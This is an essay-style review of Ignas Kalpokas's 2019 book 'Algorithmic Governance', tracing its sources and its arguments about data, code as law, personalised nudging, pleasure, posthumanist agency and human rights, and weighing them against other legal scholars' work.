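# Ignas Kalpokas's "Algorithmic Governance: Politics and Law in the Post-Human Era" (2019)

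## Before October 2019: the author, the ideas he drew on, and the shape of the book

*Algorithmic Governance: Politics and Law in the Post-Human Era* is a short book by the Lithuanian political and media theorist Ignas Kalpokas. Palgrave Macmillan published it in October 2019. Kalpokas argues that software now regulates much of everyday life by collecting data about people, finding patterns, predicting what they will do and arranging the choices in front of them. He calls this algorithmic governance and treats it as a form of regulation distinct from law. He also thinks nobody can understand it properly while assuming that humans are at the centre of things.

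In a passage from the book's second page, which the host of the Algorithmic Governance Research Network's *Black Box* podcast reproduced in 2021, Kalpokas describes a way of governing that doesn't depend on understanding causes. It involves gathering as much data as possible, looking for robust correlations and acting on the predictions that follow. An online shop that works this way doesn't need to know why people who buy tents also buy head torches, only that they do. Kalpokas thinks this harms the person, because the data trail comes to stand in for the customer who left it.

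### From sovereignty to post-truth

Kalpokas studied the theory of the state before he wrote about software. His doctoral thesis at the University of Nottingham, *The question of ordering* (2016), examines the state, sovereignty, law and politics through two thinkers whom scholars usually treat as opposites: Benedict Spinoza, the seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher, and Carl Schmitt, the twentieth-century German jurist. Kalpokas reads Spinoza as seeing the state and its laws as tools for holding together people who mostly do not live by reason. He reads Schmitt as arguing that human existence has no firm foundation, so political order needs something close to religious belief to sustain it. Kalpokas used both thinkers to develop a model of "ordering" as a process that never finishes, which replaces the idea of "order" as a settled condition.

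Kalpokas then published a book with nearly the same title, *Creativity and Limitation in Political Communities* (2018). *Dr. I.Kalpokas Published New International Monograph*, an announcement from Vytautas Magnus University in Kaunas, where he lectured, linked the book to the rise of anti-establishment feeling in Western democracies. Neither description mentions algorithms.

Kalpokas turned towards media with *A Political Theory of Post-Truth*, which is dated 2019 but was out by August 2018, fourteen months before *Algorithmic Governance*. Post-truth usually means a political climate in which facts count for less than the appeal of a story. Kalpokas calls it a collusion, whereas most accounts treat it as manipulation, in which a liar deceives an audience. In his account, audiences willingly take up aspirational stories that they help communicators make, and a shared effort to get more pleasure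 out of encountering the world drives the collusion.

That claim matters for *Algorithmic Governance*, which has a chapter on pleasure, because people who collude in their own misinformation for enjoyment may well collude in their own regulation for the same reason. By the time of the later book, Kalpokas was Senior Lecturer of Public Communication at Vytautas Magnus and Assistant Professor of International Relations and Development at LCC International University, also in Lithuania.

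### Code as a regulator

The title of the book's third chapter, "The Code That Is Law", echoes a slogan from 1999. According to the legal scholar Julie Cohen (2023), the study of technology and law began with Lawrence Lessig's *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* and Joel Reidenberg's article "Lex Informatica", which examined how governments might reassert themselves within pathways already set by networks and code.

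Lessig claims that software and hardware regulate behaviour, as laws do, by determining what people can do online. Lessig (2000) summarised the argument in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*. The internet's basic protocols pass data along without identifying the sender or inspecting the content, which makes it hard for governments to control speech. Lessig argued that this freedom was a property of the code, although many people at the time thought it was inherent to the internet. Code can change, he wrote, and companies were already adding layers to identify users and rate content.

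Lessig's everyday example is proving your age. A driver's licence shows your name and address along with your date of birth, because there is no simpler way to tie a paper card to its holder. A website could check only that you are an adult, or it could use a "one-card-shows-all" design, which hands over everything on the certificate whenever you need to prove one item. Both designs keep children out, but how much privacy adults keep depends on the programmers and the incentives they face, unless law or the market makes privacy worth their while. Lessig concluded that some form of regulation is unavoidable, because private interests write the rules when government stays away.

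### Nudge and hypernudge

An age check of this kind either lets you through or blocks you, but much of what Kalpokas writes about is gentler. In 2008 the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the word "nudge" for any change in choice architecture, the way options are arranged, that shifts people's behaviour predictably "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". Their standard example is a cafeteria that puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake. The cake is still there at the same price, but more people take the fruit because they make many everyday choices using mental shortcuts and tend to favour whatever is closest.

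The fruit stays in the same place for every customer. Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, which was printed in 2017, asked what happens when data lets the arrangement change for each person from moment to moment. She compared a speed hump with Google Maps. Neither compels the driver, who can take the hump at speed and put up with the jolt, or ignore the suggested turn. But the hump is crude, and slows an ambulance as much as any other vehicle. When a driver misses a turn, Google Maps works out a new route from the car's new position and live traffic data.

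A hypernudge is a nudge that software personalises and continually updates. Yeung describes three loops of adjustment. The software refines what a person sees based on their behaviour; it sends data back to the designer, who can store it and use it for other things; and it adjusts to trends across the whole population. A hypernudge can also reach far more people than a speed hump, which affects a car or two at a time, since a single change at Facebook can reach millions of people at once.

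Yeung's example of the search engine shows the worry better than Google Maps, which helps drivers arrive quickly, as they want to. Google puts paid listings at the top and ranks the rest by its own measure of relevance. The searcher can read through hundreds of thousands of results but will probably stop after a page or two. The ranking therefore influences what she clicks on, and Google has a commercial interest in her choice. Yeung doubted that asking users to consent to a privacy notice settles whether this is legitimate, and thought unchecked commercial use of such techniques might seriously damage democratic participation.

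### Who collects the data, and why

This personalising needs data, and Kalpokas starts with the economy that supplies it. In the platform economy, a few firms connect users with providers and use the resulting data to target and discipline both. A ride-hailing app, for example, matches passengers with drivers, records every trip, and can drop a driver whose ratings fall. The data comes from datafication, which Mejias and Couldry (2019) define as the quantification of human life through digital information, very often for economic value. Their *Datafication* was published a month after Kalpokas's book.

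Kalpokas draws on Shoshana Zuboff, an emerita professor at Harvard Business School, to explain the motive behind it. In *Big other*, Zuboff (2015) named a form of business that makes money by predicting and modifying behaviour "surveillance capitalism". Her main example is Google. As pressure for profit grew, its leaders feared that charging for search would slow the growth in users, so they chose advertising. Advertising earns more when it is targeted more precisely, which requires data about users. Rising revenue then gave the company reason to collect more data, down to misspelled words and pages viewed. Engineers called these by-products "data exhaust", a term that, as Zuboff notes, makes people less likely to contest their extraction.

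Someone who searches for running shoes and then sees shoe advertisements for a week has therefore been first a source of data and then a target for the advertising based on it. In his introduction, Kalpokas quotes Zuboff's sentence on this double role.

She also argues from history that Henry Ford needed the public as both workers and buyers, and that this dependence eventually brought wages and job security. Google, by contrast, sells to advertisers and employs few people. In 2014 the three largest Silicon Valley companies earned $247 billion with 137,000 employees, while Detroit's three big carmakers had earned $250 billion in 1990 with 1.2 million. Zuboff's later definition, at the start of *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), is angrier and includes the phrase "parasitic economic logic".

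"Extraction" may not be quite the right word. Users of a free search engine get something they value, and Zuboff herself describes the early web as a response to real wants. She answers that companies take the data without dialogue or consent. Kalpokas's interest in pleasure adds a further difficulty, because people who enjoy a service are harder to describe simply as its victims.

### What "post-human" means

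By "Post-Human Era" in the subtitle, Kalpokas is referring to posthumanism, a body of thought that rejects anthropocentrism, the view that humans hold a privileged place as agents and as objects of concern. He does not mean that humans are about to die out or give way to machines. Researchers on a project at the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC) summarize the central idea of posthumanism as relations coming before entities. On this view, people become what they are through their dealings with nature, tools and one another, and do not exist as finished individuals beforehand.

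In the Google Maps example, the route results from a driver in a hurry, a phone, a program and the movements of thousands of other cars. Neither "the driver" nor "the software" is therefore a good answer to the question of who chose it. A posthumanist studies that whole arrangement.

Transhumanism is easily confused with posthumanism, but it is a different movement. Transhumanists want to improve human beings through technology, such as radical life extension or uploading minds to computers, and some use "posthuman" for the resulting being. In *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, Antihumanism, Metahumanism, and New Materialisms*, the philosopher Francesca Ferrando (2013) calls this an "ultra-humanism", since transhumanists keep the human at the centre and aim to enhance it. Posthumanists want to give up the centre altogether. Ferrando adds that they do not want to replace people with machines at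 the centre, and that their position does not depend on any "death" of the human, even a symbolic one.

### Seven chapters in 120 pages

Palgrave published the book in Palgrave Pivot, its format for short monographs, as an e-book on 15 October 2019 and in hardcover ten days later. *Algorithmic Governance* (Kalpokas, 2019) has seven chapters. The descriptions here follow the chapter abstracts.

1. "Introduction: I'll Be Watching You…" (pages 1–10): the platform economy, and the spread of its logic from business into the governance of everyday life.
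2. "Data: The Premise of New Governance" (11–25): the datafication of public life, private surroundings and the human body, which makes people predictable and their lives saleable.
3. "The Code That Is Law" (27–47): a comparison of algorithms with law, the traditional regulator.
4. "Personalisation, Emotion, and Nudging" (49–65): pleasure as a condition of algorithmic power, and nudges so strong that people cannot fail to pick the intended option.
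5. "Agency and the Posthuman Shape of Law" (67–88): the case for locating agency in assemblages, groupings of people, code and devices, in place of humans alone.
6. "Dis-imagining Rights, Legitimacy, and the Foundations of Politics" (89–106): what algorithmic governance does to some provisions of two human rights texts, and to political legitimacy.
7. "Conclusion/Manifesto: Just Another Brick in the Wall? (Hint: No)" (107–116): the treatment of humans as resources for efficient use, and love as the nearest thing to a way out.

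The first chapter title comes from a song by The Police and the last from one by Pink Floyd. In his Lithuanian review of the book, *Posthumanistinis etiudas apie algoritminį valdymą*, Žekevičius (2021) numbers only the five chapters between the introduction and conclusion, so his "third chapter", on pleasure, is the book's Chapter 4.

The words "Politics and Law" in the subtitle are also likely to mislead, as Žekevičius points out. Kalpokas compares code with law, and Chapter 6 discusses electorates and public authorities, but its abstract says the treatment is not exhaustive. He deliberately gives parliaments, courts and statutes much less room than everyday life online. He sees law as dealing mainly with the essential dealings and conditions of life, whereas algorithmic governance works on small things and on where attention goes. He writes that to grasp its reach, "one must focus on the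 mundane" (p. 57), meaning the minute-to-minute effect of sorting and ranking.

Kalpokas's earlier work may explain why he still kept the words "politics" and "law." In his thesis, he had already treated both as parts of a continuous process of ordering. On that view, the ranking of a news feed can count as politics even though no legislature has voted on it.

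## How algorithms govern: the book's argument about data, code and pleasure

In his first four chapters, Kalpokas builds an account of how this regulation of small things works. Platforms collect data about almost everything people do. Only software can sort that much data, so it comes to arrange what people see and can do. People accept this largely because they enjoy it.

### Governing by correlation

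Kalpokas, quoting the political theorist David Chandler, says that governing by correlation tackles problems through "their effects rather than their causation". Suppose, to use an example that is not his, that too many patients miss their hospital appointments. The hospital could ask them why, and might learn that the last bus leaves too early. Or it could run its records through a program that finds which kinds of patient tend to miss appointments, and then double-book their slots. The program gives a quick answer without anyone needing to know about the bus, but the bus still leaves too early. A patient who has since bought a car will also keep getting a double-booked slot until her records change. Kalpokas objects to this kind of harm, in which people are treated according to their records rather than who they are.

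Acting on correlations is sometimes reasonable. A spam filter works well enough without a theory of why people send spam. The objection to relying on correlations is stronger when someone could have dealt with the cause, or when a correlation determines what a particular person gets.

Kalpokas argues that five developments listed by Andrew McAfee and Erik Brynjolfsson make this kind of governance possible. Sensors supply the data, algorithms find patterns in it, networks carry the data and the results cheaply, the cloud provides storage and computing space, and better hardware speeds up all of it.

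Kalpokas thinks that people produce value twice, first as sources of data and then as its targets. Their data is a kind of capital, which a company can sell or let others use. They produce value again when the company acts on what it has learned and they buy something or vote for a particular candidate. Including votes extends his argument beyond shopping. Very little of this requires people to contribute deliberately. Someone who posts a photograph chooses to share the picture, but posting it also produces data about when and how she did so.

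Fitness trackers and connected appliances now also record the body and the home. In the abstract of his second chapter, Kalpokas writes that the largest platforms gain most because of network effects. A service becomes more useful as more people join it, so the biggest one attracts still more users and can observe and predict more of them. He concludes that there is "no more outside" to commercial data. In the introduction he writes, slightly more cautiously, that there will be no outside of digital platforms "very soon (if not already)". Either people will have to do things through platforms, he argues, or platforms will watch them even when they aren't using one.

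These two possibilities aren't equally worrying. A company could hold data on someone who has never opened an account, since her friends upload their address books and photographs of her. But a platform can't rank a news feed for a person who never looks at it. So a platform can collect data on more people than it can steer, because it can only steer those who act through its software.

### A taxi driver under two regimes

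In his third chapter, Kalpokas argues that decisions and actions "must conform to digitally coded affordances". An affordance is what an object or a piece of software lets its user do. For instance, an applicant whose case fits none of the boxes on a paper form can write a note in the margin. If she fills in a web form with five options and no free-text field, she has to pick one of the five to reach the next page.

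Kalpokas then compares algorithms with law. In the abstract, he names four differences: how powerful and pervasive they are, how opaque they are, whose interests they serve, and how they generally work. Taxis can illustrate all four, though the example is not from the book. A city might have a written rule that drivers may not refuse short trips, with a fine and eventually the loss of their licence as penalties. A ride-hailing company might want the same thing from its drivers. Its app offers each trip to a driver for fifteen seconds and records whether she accepts. If she often declines, the app ranks her below other drivers, and if her score falls far enough, it deactivates her account.

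The app is much more pervasive. The city's rule is enforced only when a passenger complains or an inspector is watching, so a driver can turn down many short trips before anything happens to her. The app records every refusal and, through the ranking, affects which offers she gets next. It does this hundreds of times a week, in matters no council would bother to regulate.

It is also harder to understand. The driver can look up the city's rule or pay a lawyer to explain it. The company probably publishes some policies too, but the legal theorists Ződi and Bódig (2025), in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, call such documents "only the tip of the iceberg", because platforms embed a vast number of effective norms in their code. One of their examples is how rides are distributed among taxi drivers. On a quiet evening, a driver may be unable to tell whether few people want a taxi or the app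 has ranked her low.

A city council answers to voters and should weigh the interests of passengers, drivers and everyone else on the road, while the company answers to its owners. Kalpokas describes the platform economy as a way of making money from efficiency. The contrast with law is less sharp than it looks, because passengers want a car quickly under either system and taxi regulation can protect existing licence holders from competition. Still, the driver can campaign against a councillor but has no comparable power over the company.

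Perhaps the largest difference is in how the city and the app work. The city tells the driver what to do and deals with her afterwards if she disobeys, and she remains a taxi driver until it has heard her case. The app acts beforehand, by changing what appears on her screen. If it deactivates her, she gets no more trips, so she has no rule left to break. Žekevičius reports that Kalpokas sees this as part of a wider shift from a logic of discipline to one of control (pp. 6, 36). Discipline, roughly, corrects people who depart from a fixed standard, while control keeps adjusting the conditions in which they act. Kalpokas also cites the sociologist Steffen Mau, who thinks that people whose every step feeds an evaluation system lose the freedom to ignore its expectations. A driver who stays cheerful with a rude passenger to get five stars is one example.

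### Why the software has to please

The driver keeps the app open because she needs the income. Most people on most platforms are under no such pressure, and a ranking has no effect on someone who has closed the app. Kalpokas therefore thinks scholars of algorithmic governance have been wrong to leave out pleasure. Platforms compete constantly for attention, and a platform that fails to satisfy people can't have any power over them "in the first place".

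Kalpokas writes that the aim is "an intuitive choice pattern that directs audience attention in predictable and programmable ways" (p. 52, quoted by Žekevičius). The person is "either known or made to associate" this pattern with pleasure. The words "or made" matter because a company can help create the tastes it satisfies, as well as use existing ones. For example, it might learn from data that someone likes cookery videos and show her more of them, or it might teach her to feel a small thrill at each notification. Žekevičius connects the same page with a shift from power that acts on people from outside to power that acts from within.

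Kalpokas describes more of the mechanism in *Joy to the World* (2019), an article on post-truth. Political communicators can use software that estimates the emotion in people's posts to watch how different parts of an audience respond to a story as it spreads. If one group loses interest, they can change the story for that group and leave it as it was for everyone else. People return to sources that have pleased them before, so the habit strengthens with use. Kalpokas adds that Yeung's hypernudging works best on people whom the software has sorted into groups with shared feelings. Members of these groups confirm one another's reactions and define themselves against outsiders who react differently.

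Kalpokas also argues, following the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, that positive feelings improve physical as well as mental well-being, so seeking them is more than "mere decadent hedonism". He repeats a claim that emotions and other unconscious processes make up about 98 per cent of brain activity and conscious reflection only 2 per cent, but it isn't obvious how anyone would measure this, and his argument doesn't need it.

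Kalpokas then warns against an "overly dramatic tone". The data come from people's everyday lives, so one could reasonably claim that the resulting nudges reflect those lives intimately, perhaps before people understand themselves. "We get what we (are deemed to) need," he writes. The difficulty is mostly in the bracketed words. A viewer who gets what she needs has little to complain about, but if a company judges what she needs, it matters who made that judgment and what they stood to gain.

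Another problem is that platforms can record clicks and viewing time much more easily than enjoyment. Someone scrolling through bad news at two in the morning is giving the platform her attention but may not be enjoying herself. Kalpokas can answer that people take satisfaction in having their fears confirmed, and in the article he does say that post-truth politicians play on fears. That may be true, but if "pleasure" covers dread and anger as well as delight, it comes close to meaning whatever holds attention, and the claim that platforms must please people to keep their attention becomes nearly true by definition. It seems safer to say that pleasure is one important way of holding people, alongside outrage, habit and, in the driver's case, the need to earn a living.

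### Options that people cannot fail to choose

In the second half of the pleasure chapter, Kalpokas makes the stronger claim that nudging now goes beyond encouragement, because designers can arrange options so that "individuals simply cannot fail to choose the option intended by the choice architect". Taken literally, this is not a nudge, since a nudge by definition leaves the other options open.

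One could read Kalpokas as exaggerating. Perhaps all the alternatives are still available and nearly everybody picks the intended one. That would be a very strong nudge, but "cannot fail" would be wrong, because a prediction that 95 people in 100 will do something doesn't compel any of them to do it. Even this weaker claim would require counting how many people choose otherwise.

Another reading fits the word "stacked" better. A film service might fill a viewer's screen with twelve films, all its own productions. She is free to choose among them and may enjoy her choice, but she had no part in drawing up the list, and the company gets what it wanted whichever film she picks. *Joy to the World* describes people who end up "'freely' choosing" what a political or business actor has prescribed. The viewer can still search for a thirteenth film, though, if it occurs to her and the service carries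 it.

The publisher's description of the book suggests that Kalpokas's account covers both cases, since it describes algorithmic governance as ranging from nudging to "outright structuration of behaviour through digital architecture". Stacked options seem to belong near the structuration end, and the chapter would have been clearer if its abstract had not discussed them under the heading of nudging.

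Ződi and Bódig report a distinction drawn by the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt. Technology is regulative when it nudges people in some direction without taking away their freedom of action, and constitutive when it systematically excludes the alternatives. Ződi and Bódig's clearest example of exclusion, from the legal scholar Roger Brownsword, is a golf cart with GPS controls that prevent it from leaving a designated path, whereas golfers can still ignore a sign asking them to keep off the grass. They also count measures that make a violation "unfeasibly difficult" as exclusion, so the line between the two categories is partly a matter of degree. An option buried under six menus is technically available, but a designer may have put it there because she knows that almost nobody will look for it.

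### What a written rule has that code lacks

When software rules out an option, nobody has to decide whether a person was right to choose it. In *Digisprudence*, the legal scholar Diver (2022) sees a drawback in this and describes code as "both more, and less, than law". It is more than law because designers can directly settle what users are able to do, and less because it lacks the safeguards that constitutional democracies have built around how legal rules are made and applied.

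One of those safeguards comes from law being written as text. Somebody has to read a rule and work out what it requires before it can affect anyone's behaviour, which gives people a chance to interpret it, argue about it or disobey it. Code removes that chance. Diver gives the example of a speed camera, which can register that a car is travelling below, at or above the limit, and can either take a photograph or not. The camera has no category for ambulances, but a person who checks the photograph afterwards and sees one can cancel the penalty.

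Diver takes a second example from the legal theorist Zenon Bańkowski, in which a library lends electronic books that delete themselves when the loan period ends. A human librarian might give a few extra days to a student who fell ill before her exams, but the software will not, unless its designer thought to build in an appeal. Diver argues more generally that a programmer has to decide in advance which facts will count. Suppose the taxi driver declines six trips in a row because her child's school has called. She could explain this at a licensing hearing, but the app may have no way to record her reason for declining.

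In *Digisprudence*, a doctoral thesis that later became a book, Diver (2019) lists the traits that distinguish code as a regulator. Code applies rules rigidly, is opaque, takes effect immediately, resists change, is pervasive and is produced by private companies. Much of this list overlaps with Kalpokas's four points, though the thesis dates from April 2019, six months before *Algorithmic Governance* came out. Diver draws a more practical conclusion, which is that designers should have to give any software people use ways to contest it in court, transparency about its origin, purpose and operation, real choices, delays long enough for users to understand what is happening, and oversight that allows faults to be corrected. A ride-hailing app designed this way might give a driver a week's warning before deactivation, with reasons, and let her reply to a human being.

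Some software is rigid, but the software that most interests Kalpokas is less so. A personalised ranking can respond to thousands of details about a driver, which makes it far less crude than a speed camera. Diver distinguishes fixed "if–then" code from systems that learn from data, but maintains that both raise the same questions of legitimacy. That seems right. A system that uses more facts about the driver may treat her better on average, but if even experts can't explain her low ranking, she has nothing specific to dispute.

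### Does code replace law?

Ződi and Bódig doubt that code is about to replace law. They never mention Kalpokas, so their article is only an indirect test of his argument. They answer Hildebrandt, Brownsword and William Lucy, who has written of the "death of law". Lucy argues that modern law treats the people it addresses as identical abstract beings, judges them all by the same general standards and accepts only a few excuses, and that control by technology has none of these features.

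Ződi and Bódig reply that this describes only the older branches of law, such as crime, contract and property. States also issue enormous numbers of what they call compliance regulations, including safety standards for buildings and qualification requirements for professionals. These spell out what people must do, often step by step, and leave much less room for argument afterwards. Many would translate easily into a checklist or an algorithm. In the taxi example, the rule about short trips belongs to the older kind of law, but a city can also require every cab to carry a sealed meter that calculates the fare, so the driver has no say in it.

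Ződi and Bódig also argue that control by code shifts legal responsibility without abolishing it. When golf carts can't leave the path, golfers no longer need a rule telling them to stay on it, but somebody still configures the carts, and the state can regulate that person by law. States can thus constrain many people indirectly by regulating a few. The two conclude that the practical problem is how to balance legal and technical ways of guiding behaviour, and that writers on the subject have overstated how new the technical ones are.

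Kalpokas can claim that algorithmic governance is distinct from law without holding that law is dying. The objection does weaken his fourth point, about how algorithmic governance works. The app looks very different from a city rule that a driver can break and then defend breaking, but much less different from the sealed meter. His points about opacity and interests hold up better, because a public authority issues the meter's rules and anyone can read them. Algorithmic governance may therefore be distinct less because it uses software than because private companies own the software and keep its workings to themselves.

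Ződi and Bódig are close to Kalpokas's view, particularly on platforms. They describe code as the default means of control there and observe that users "barely encounter the state". Regulators often lack the companies' expertise and end up negotiating rules with a handful of them. Ződi and Bódig write that nothing guarantees public authorities will strike a reasonable balance in the long run.

Their reply does not address the argument about pleasure, because they consider only technology that makes violations impossible or unfeasibly difficult. A feed that keeps someone watching for another hour does so without forbidding anything, so closing it is not a violation.

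## People, rights and love: the book's posthumanist answer and its reception to 2021

When someone watches a feed for an hour longer than she meant to, it is hard to say whether she chose to or the company made her do it. Kalpokas warns in his introduction that human agency "becomes debatable" once software tracks and scores what people do, and he returns to the problem in his fifth chapter.

### Agency in assemblages

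In the abstract of that chapter, Kalpokas locates agency in assemblages of humans, code and technological artefacts. He thinks the idea that humans are privileged as agents is no longer sustainable, but he also denies that algorithms are "the unconditional masters of (human) life". Žekevičius adds that Kalpokas sees humans and machines as dependent on one another, and being human as fluid and hybrid (pp. 75, 112).

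Suppose, in an example not from the book, that a navigation app starts sending drivers down a narrow lane beside a primary school to avoid a jam on the main road. Soon hundreds of cars use the lane every morning, and one of them knocks down a child. As with the Google Maps route, neither "the driver chose" nor "the algorithm decided" is a sufficient explanation. None of the drivers wanted to fill a quiet lane with traffic, and the program would have had no effect if they had ignored it. The cars could also use the lane only because it had no bollards.

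Looking at the whole arrangement helps people prevent another accident. If they only blame the driver, the company's program will give the next driver the same suggestion. The council could instead close the lane at school hours, or the company could make the program avoid schools.

The child's parents will also want to know who should be held responsible for what happened, and the idea of an assemblage is less helpful there. A phone can be part of the cause, but it can't apologise or pay damages. If agency belongs to the whole arrangement, the driver, the company and the council can each blame the others. Kalpokas makes responsibility harder to assign by saying that his outlook allows for treating nonhuman agents "on par with human ones".

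I-CONnect's *AI, the Rule of Law and Algorithmic Rule by Law*, which deals with public administration, warns of a "rule of coders" in place of a "rule of code", because the few people who design AI systems gain influence over public decisions. In the lane example, someone at the company decided that the program should minimise travel time and ignore schools. Kalpokas could agree, since an assemblage may include people with very unequal power. But he would then also need to explain who could have foreseen and prevented the harm.

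### What law asks of people

Lucy, in *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency*, gives a reason not to disregard human agents. Law tells people what to do and threatens them with penalties if they disobey, which only makes sense if they can understand a rule, think about it and control their behaviour. Lucy says it would be silly to command the trees in his garden to drop their leaves on 14 October every year. A speed limit treats drivers as people who can follow it or break it, but if engineers build cars that can't exceed the limit, drivers don't even need to know there is one.

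Lucy borrows Brownsword's term "technological management" for this second approach. He accepts that it has obvious attractions, because fewer people would die on the roads and fewer injury cases would reach the courts, but he worries about what happens to agency when regulators use it everywhere.

He defines agency minimally, as being aware of the world, deliberating about it and having some control over how one acts in it. Autonomy also requires the ability to step back from one's wants and decide which of them to act on. Someone who eats every biscuit in reach without a second thought is therefore an agent, but may not be autonomous.

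Lucy then imagines a country that replaces much of its private law with technology. Contracts execute automatically, software-enforced boundaries called geo-fences keep people off one another's land, and self-driving cars and robot surgeons never make mistakes. He thinks people there would have less agency, since they would no longer decide whether to keep a contract and might have no way to contest a boundary. He doubts they would use the time they saved for something more fulfilling, given how little respect technology companies have so far shown for their users' agency.

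To say that there is "less" agency, one has to be able to count it. Lucy adapts a measure of freedom from the philosophers Hillel Steiner and Ian Carter. Steiner takes a list of actions and calculates

freedom = F / (F + U),

where F is the number of actions a person is free to perform and U is the number that other people prevent. Lucy's example, adapted from Carter, has three actions: walking down a street, taking and drinking a glass of orange juice from someone's premises, and walking away. One person can do all three and scores 3/3. A geo-fence stops another from getting the juice, so she scores 2/3. Lucy admits that counting like this in real life would be very complicated. He also notes the irony that it would be easiest in a society that monitored everyone's movements.

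One might reply that being unable to take someone else's juice is no great loss. Lucy thinks we could regret it only if agency has value apart from the good or bad people do with it, and he leaves largely open whether it does.

The count also leaves out much of what interests Kalpokas. If a film service moves one film to the top of the screen, the viewer can still watch all the others, so neither F nor U changes. An assemblage account handles this case better because it covers how a person comes to take one option, as well as which options exist.

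Lucy agrees with Kalpokas that humans are not the only agents. On the thin definition, many animals have agency, and so do systems that observe their surroundings through data and act on the results. But Lucy thinks that transferring agency from people to machines can be a loss, because machines are tools whose value lies in their usefulness to us, while people, and quite possibly many or all other animals, also matter for their own sake.

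One can therefore stop privileging human agency and still hold that a child differs morally from a phone. Kalpokas needs some such moral difference to object to what platforms do to people, and it isn't clear that he can keep one while treating nonhuman agents as "on par" with humans.

### Human rights as a borrowed test

The difficulty comes up directly in the sixth chapter, where Kalpokas writes in the abstract that anyone who accepts a posthumanist framework can no longer reasonably rely on an assessment based on human rights. He still compares algorithmic governance with provisions of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty from 1966. He makes the comparison to show how questionable some assumptions that people take for granted have become.

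This is not necessarily a contradiction. Kalpokas can show people who believe in human rights that they are tolerating practices their own principles condemn, just as an atheist can point out that a church is breaking its own commandments. But this doesn't explain what is wrong with those practices from a posthumanist view, so Kalpokas still needs a standard of his own.

For example, Žekevičius reports Kalpokas's view that crime prevention by algorithm often conflicts with the presumption of innocence (pp. 92–94). A police program might give a man a high risk score because of where he lives and whom he knows, and officers might then stop him every few weeks. The two texts give the right to be presumed innocent to people charged with an offence, and nobody has charged him. The police may therefore be complying with the wording of the right while ignoring the principle behind it, which is that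 the state shouldn't treat someone as an offender before proving that he is one. He is arguably worse off than a defendant in one respect, because he has no trial in which a court could acquit him.

Aust's 2018 essay *Undermining Human Agency and Democratic Infrastructures?* explains why software strains human rights law more generally. Human rights law presupposes that both the person who holds the rights and the officials who owe her duties are human. Even when officials violate someone's rights, they have reasons, however terrible, that others can examine and reject. A judge can condemn an officer's prejudice if that is why he stopped the man, but an officer who stops him because of a score may be unable to say what the score is based on.

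Aust doubts that transparency, the usual remedy, will be enough. Publishing the code would give only a "very thin form of an explanation", and companies that sell the state software may claim its workings as their intellectual property.

According to Žekevičius, Kalpokas doubts whether law as traditionally understood can regulate algorithmic governance. Aust is about as worried as Kalpokas, but he keeps the Universal Declaration. He thinks it may not need replacing and calls for a political debate about how to realise the existing rights as technology changes. Aust's position seems more useful on the presumption of innocence. A parliament could forbid the police to stop anyone based on a score alone without first settling whether humans are at the centre of things.

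### Dis-imagined communities

A parliament can only do this if enough people agree that there is a problem. Kalpokas lists "dis-imagined communities" among the chapter's keywords, evidently playing on the historian Benedict Anderson's phrase "imagined communities". Anderson called a nation imagined because its members never meet most of the others, yet still picture themselves as belonging together. Newspapers helped create that picture, since a reader knew that thousands of strangers were reading the same pages that morning.

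Readers of a personalised feed have no such assurance. Two neighbours can open the same app, and one may have seen a dozen stories about the police program while the other has never heard of it. The worry, as Žekevičius summarises it, is that people in personalised cocoons of experience find it ever harder to agree on anything as a community.

Aust also fears that customised information may dissolve "the public". The Universal Declaration gives everyone the right to take part in government through "freely chosen" representatives. Read narrowly, this means only that nobody coerces the voters, but Aust suggests a broader reading in which the debate before an election must also be free of technological manipulation. His evidence is largely press reports on Russian interference in the American election of 2016, Facebook's role before the Brexit referendum and YouTube's recommendations in Germany.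 These cases show that people can use platforms to manipulate voters and that recommendations can be badly one-sided, but the claim about cocoons depends on how much two neighbours' feeds usually differ, which the cases don't show.

Software can also put people into groups they know nothing about. *On phantom publics, clusters, and collectives* describes these clusters as always changing, which makes them hard to represent collectively in any stable way. The patients whom a hospital double-books because its program predicts they won't turn up are one such group. They share a grievance, but they can't meet because none of them knows who the others are. The article proposes resisting such systems by remaining illegible to them, rather than relying on the autonomous individual of liberal thought. Illegibility may protect a patient who can keep out of the records, but it won't help her find the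 others in her group.

Kalpokas connects this with legitimacy, which he describes as a "three-way interplay between the electorates, the public authorities, and code". The simplest picture of democracy includes only voters and the authorities they choose, who make rules and can lose the next election. Software, much of it owned by unelected companies, now influences what voters learn about the authorities, and the authorities use it to make decisions about voters.

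A person can think rights are too narrow an approach to algorithmic governance without being a posthumanist. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) criticises the European rights-based model of AI regulation for evading the question of who may legitimately govern through algorithms. Its alternative comes from Reformation political thought and American constitutional doctrine.

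### Love against optimisation

Kalpokas offers his own standard in the seventh chapter, which he calls both a conclusion and a manifesto. In the chapter's abstract, he says that objectification, optimisation and commodification together turn people into resources for use "with maximum efficiency".

A company that sends carers to elderly people at home could be doing all three. Its planning software represents a widow as a list of tasks, such as washing, breakfast and pills, and makes each visit as short as the tasks allow. The company also sells the data it collects about her. The software treats the carer as a resource too, by filling every minute of her shift.

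Kalpokas rejects anthropocentrism but still objects to treating humans as resources. He describes these developments as "anthropocentrism gone wrong", by which he most likely means that people got used to seeing everything around them as material for their own purposes, and that some now see other people in the same way. On this reading, he thinks nothing should be a mere resource, including the forests and cattle that people treat that way all the time. Humans would lose their special standing but still be protected, and other things would gain some protection too.

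He explains the harm through embeddedness, the dependence of human life on its natural, social and technical surroundings. He thinks the platform economy has shifted the balance of embeddedness towards the digital. The widow needs the software to make sure that someone brings her pills, but it has displaced the ten minutes of conversation she also needs.

This partly answers the question, but it relies heavily on the idea of "balance". A teenager who spends all day online depends on her surroundings as much as a shepherd depends on his. To say that her life is out of balance, one needs some idea of what a good life contains, and the fact of dependence doesn't supply it. Lucy's suggestion that people and perhaps animals matter for their own sake would supply it without requiring humans to be unique. But it does require a distinction between beings that can fare well or badly and tools that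 can't, so Kalpokas would have to stop treating code on a par with people in this respect.

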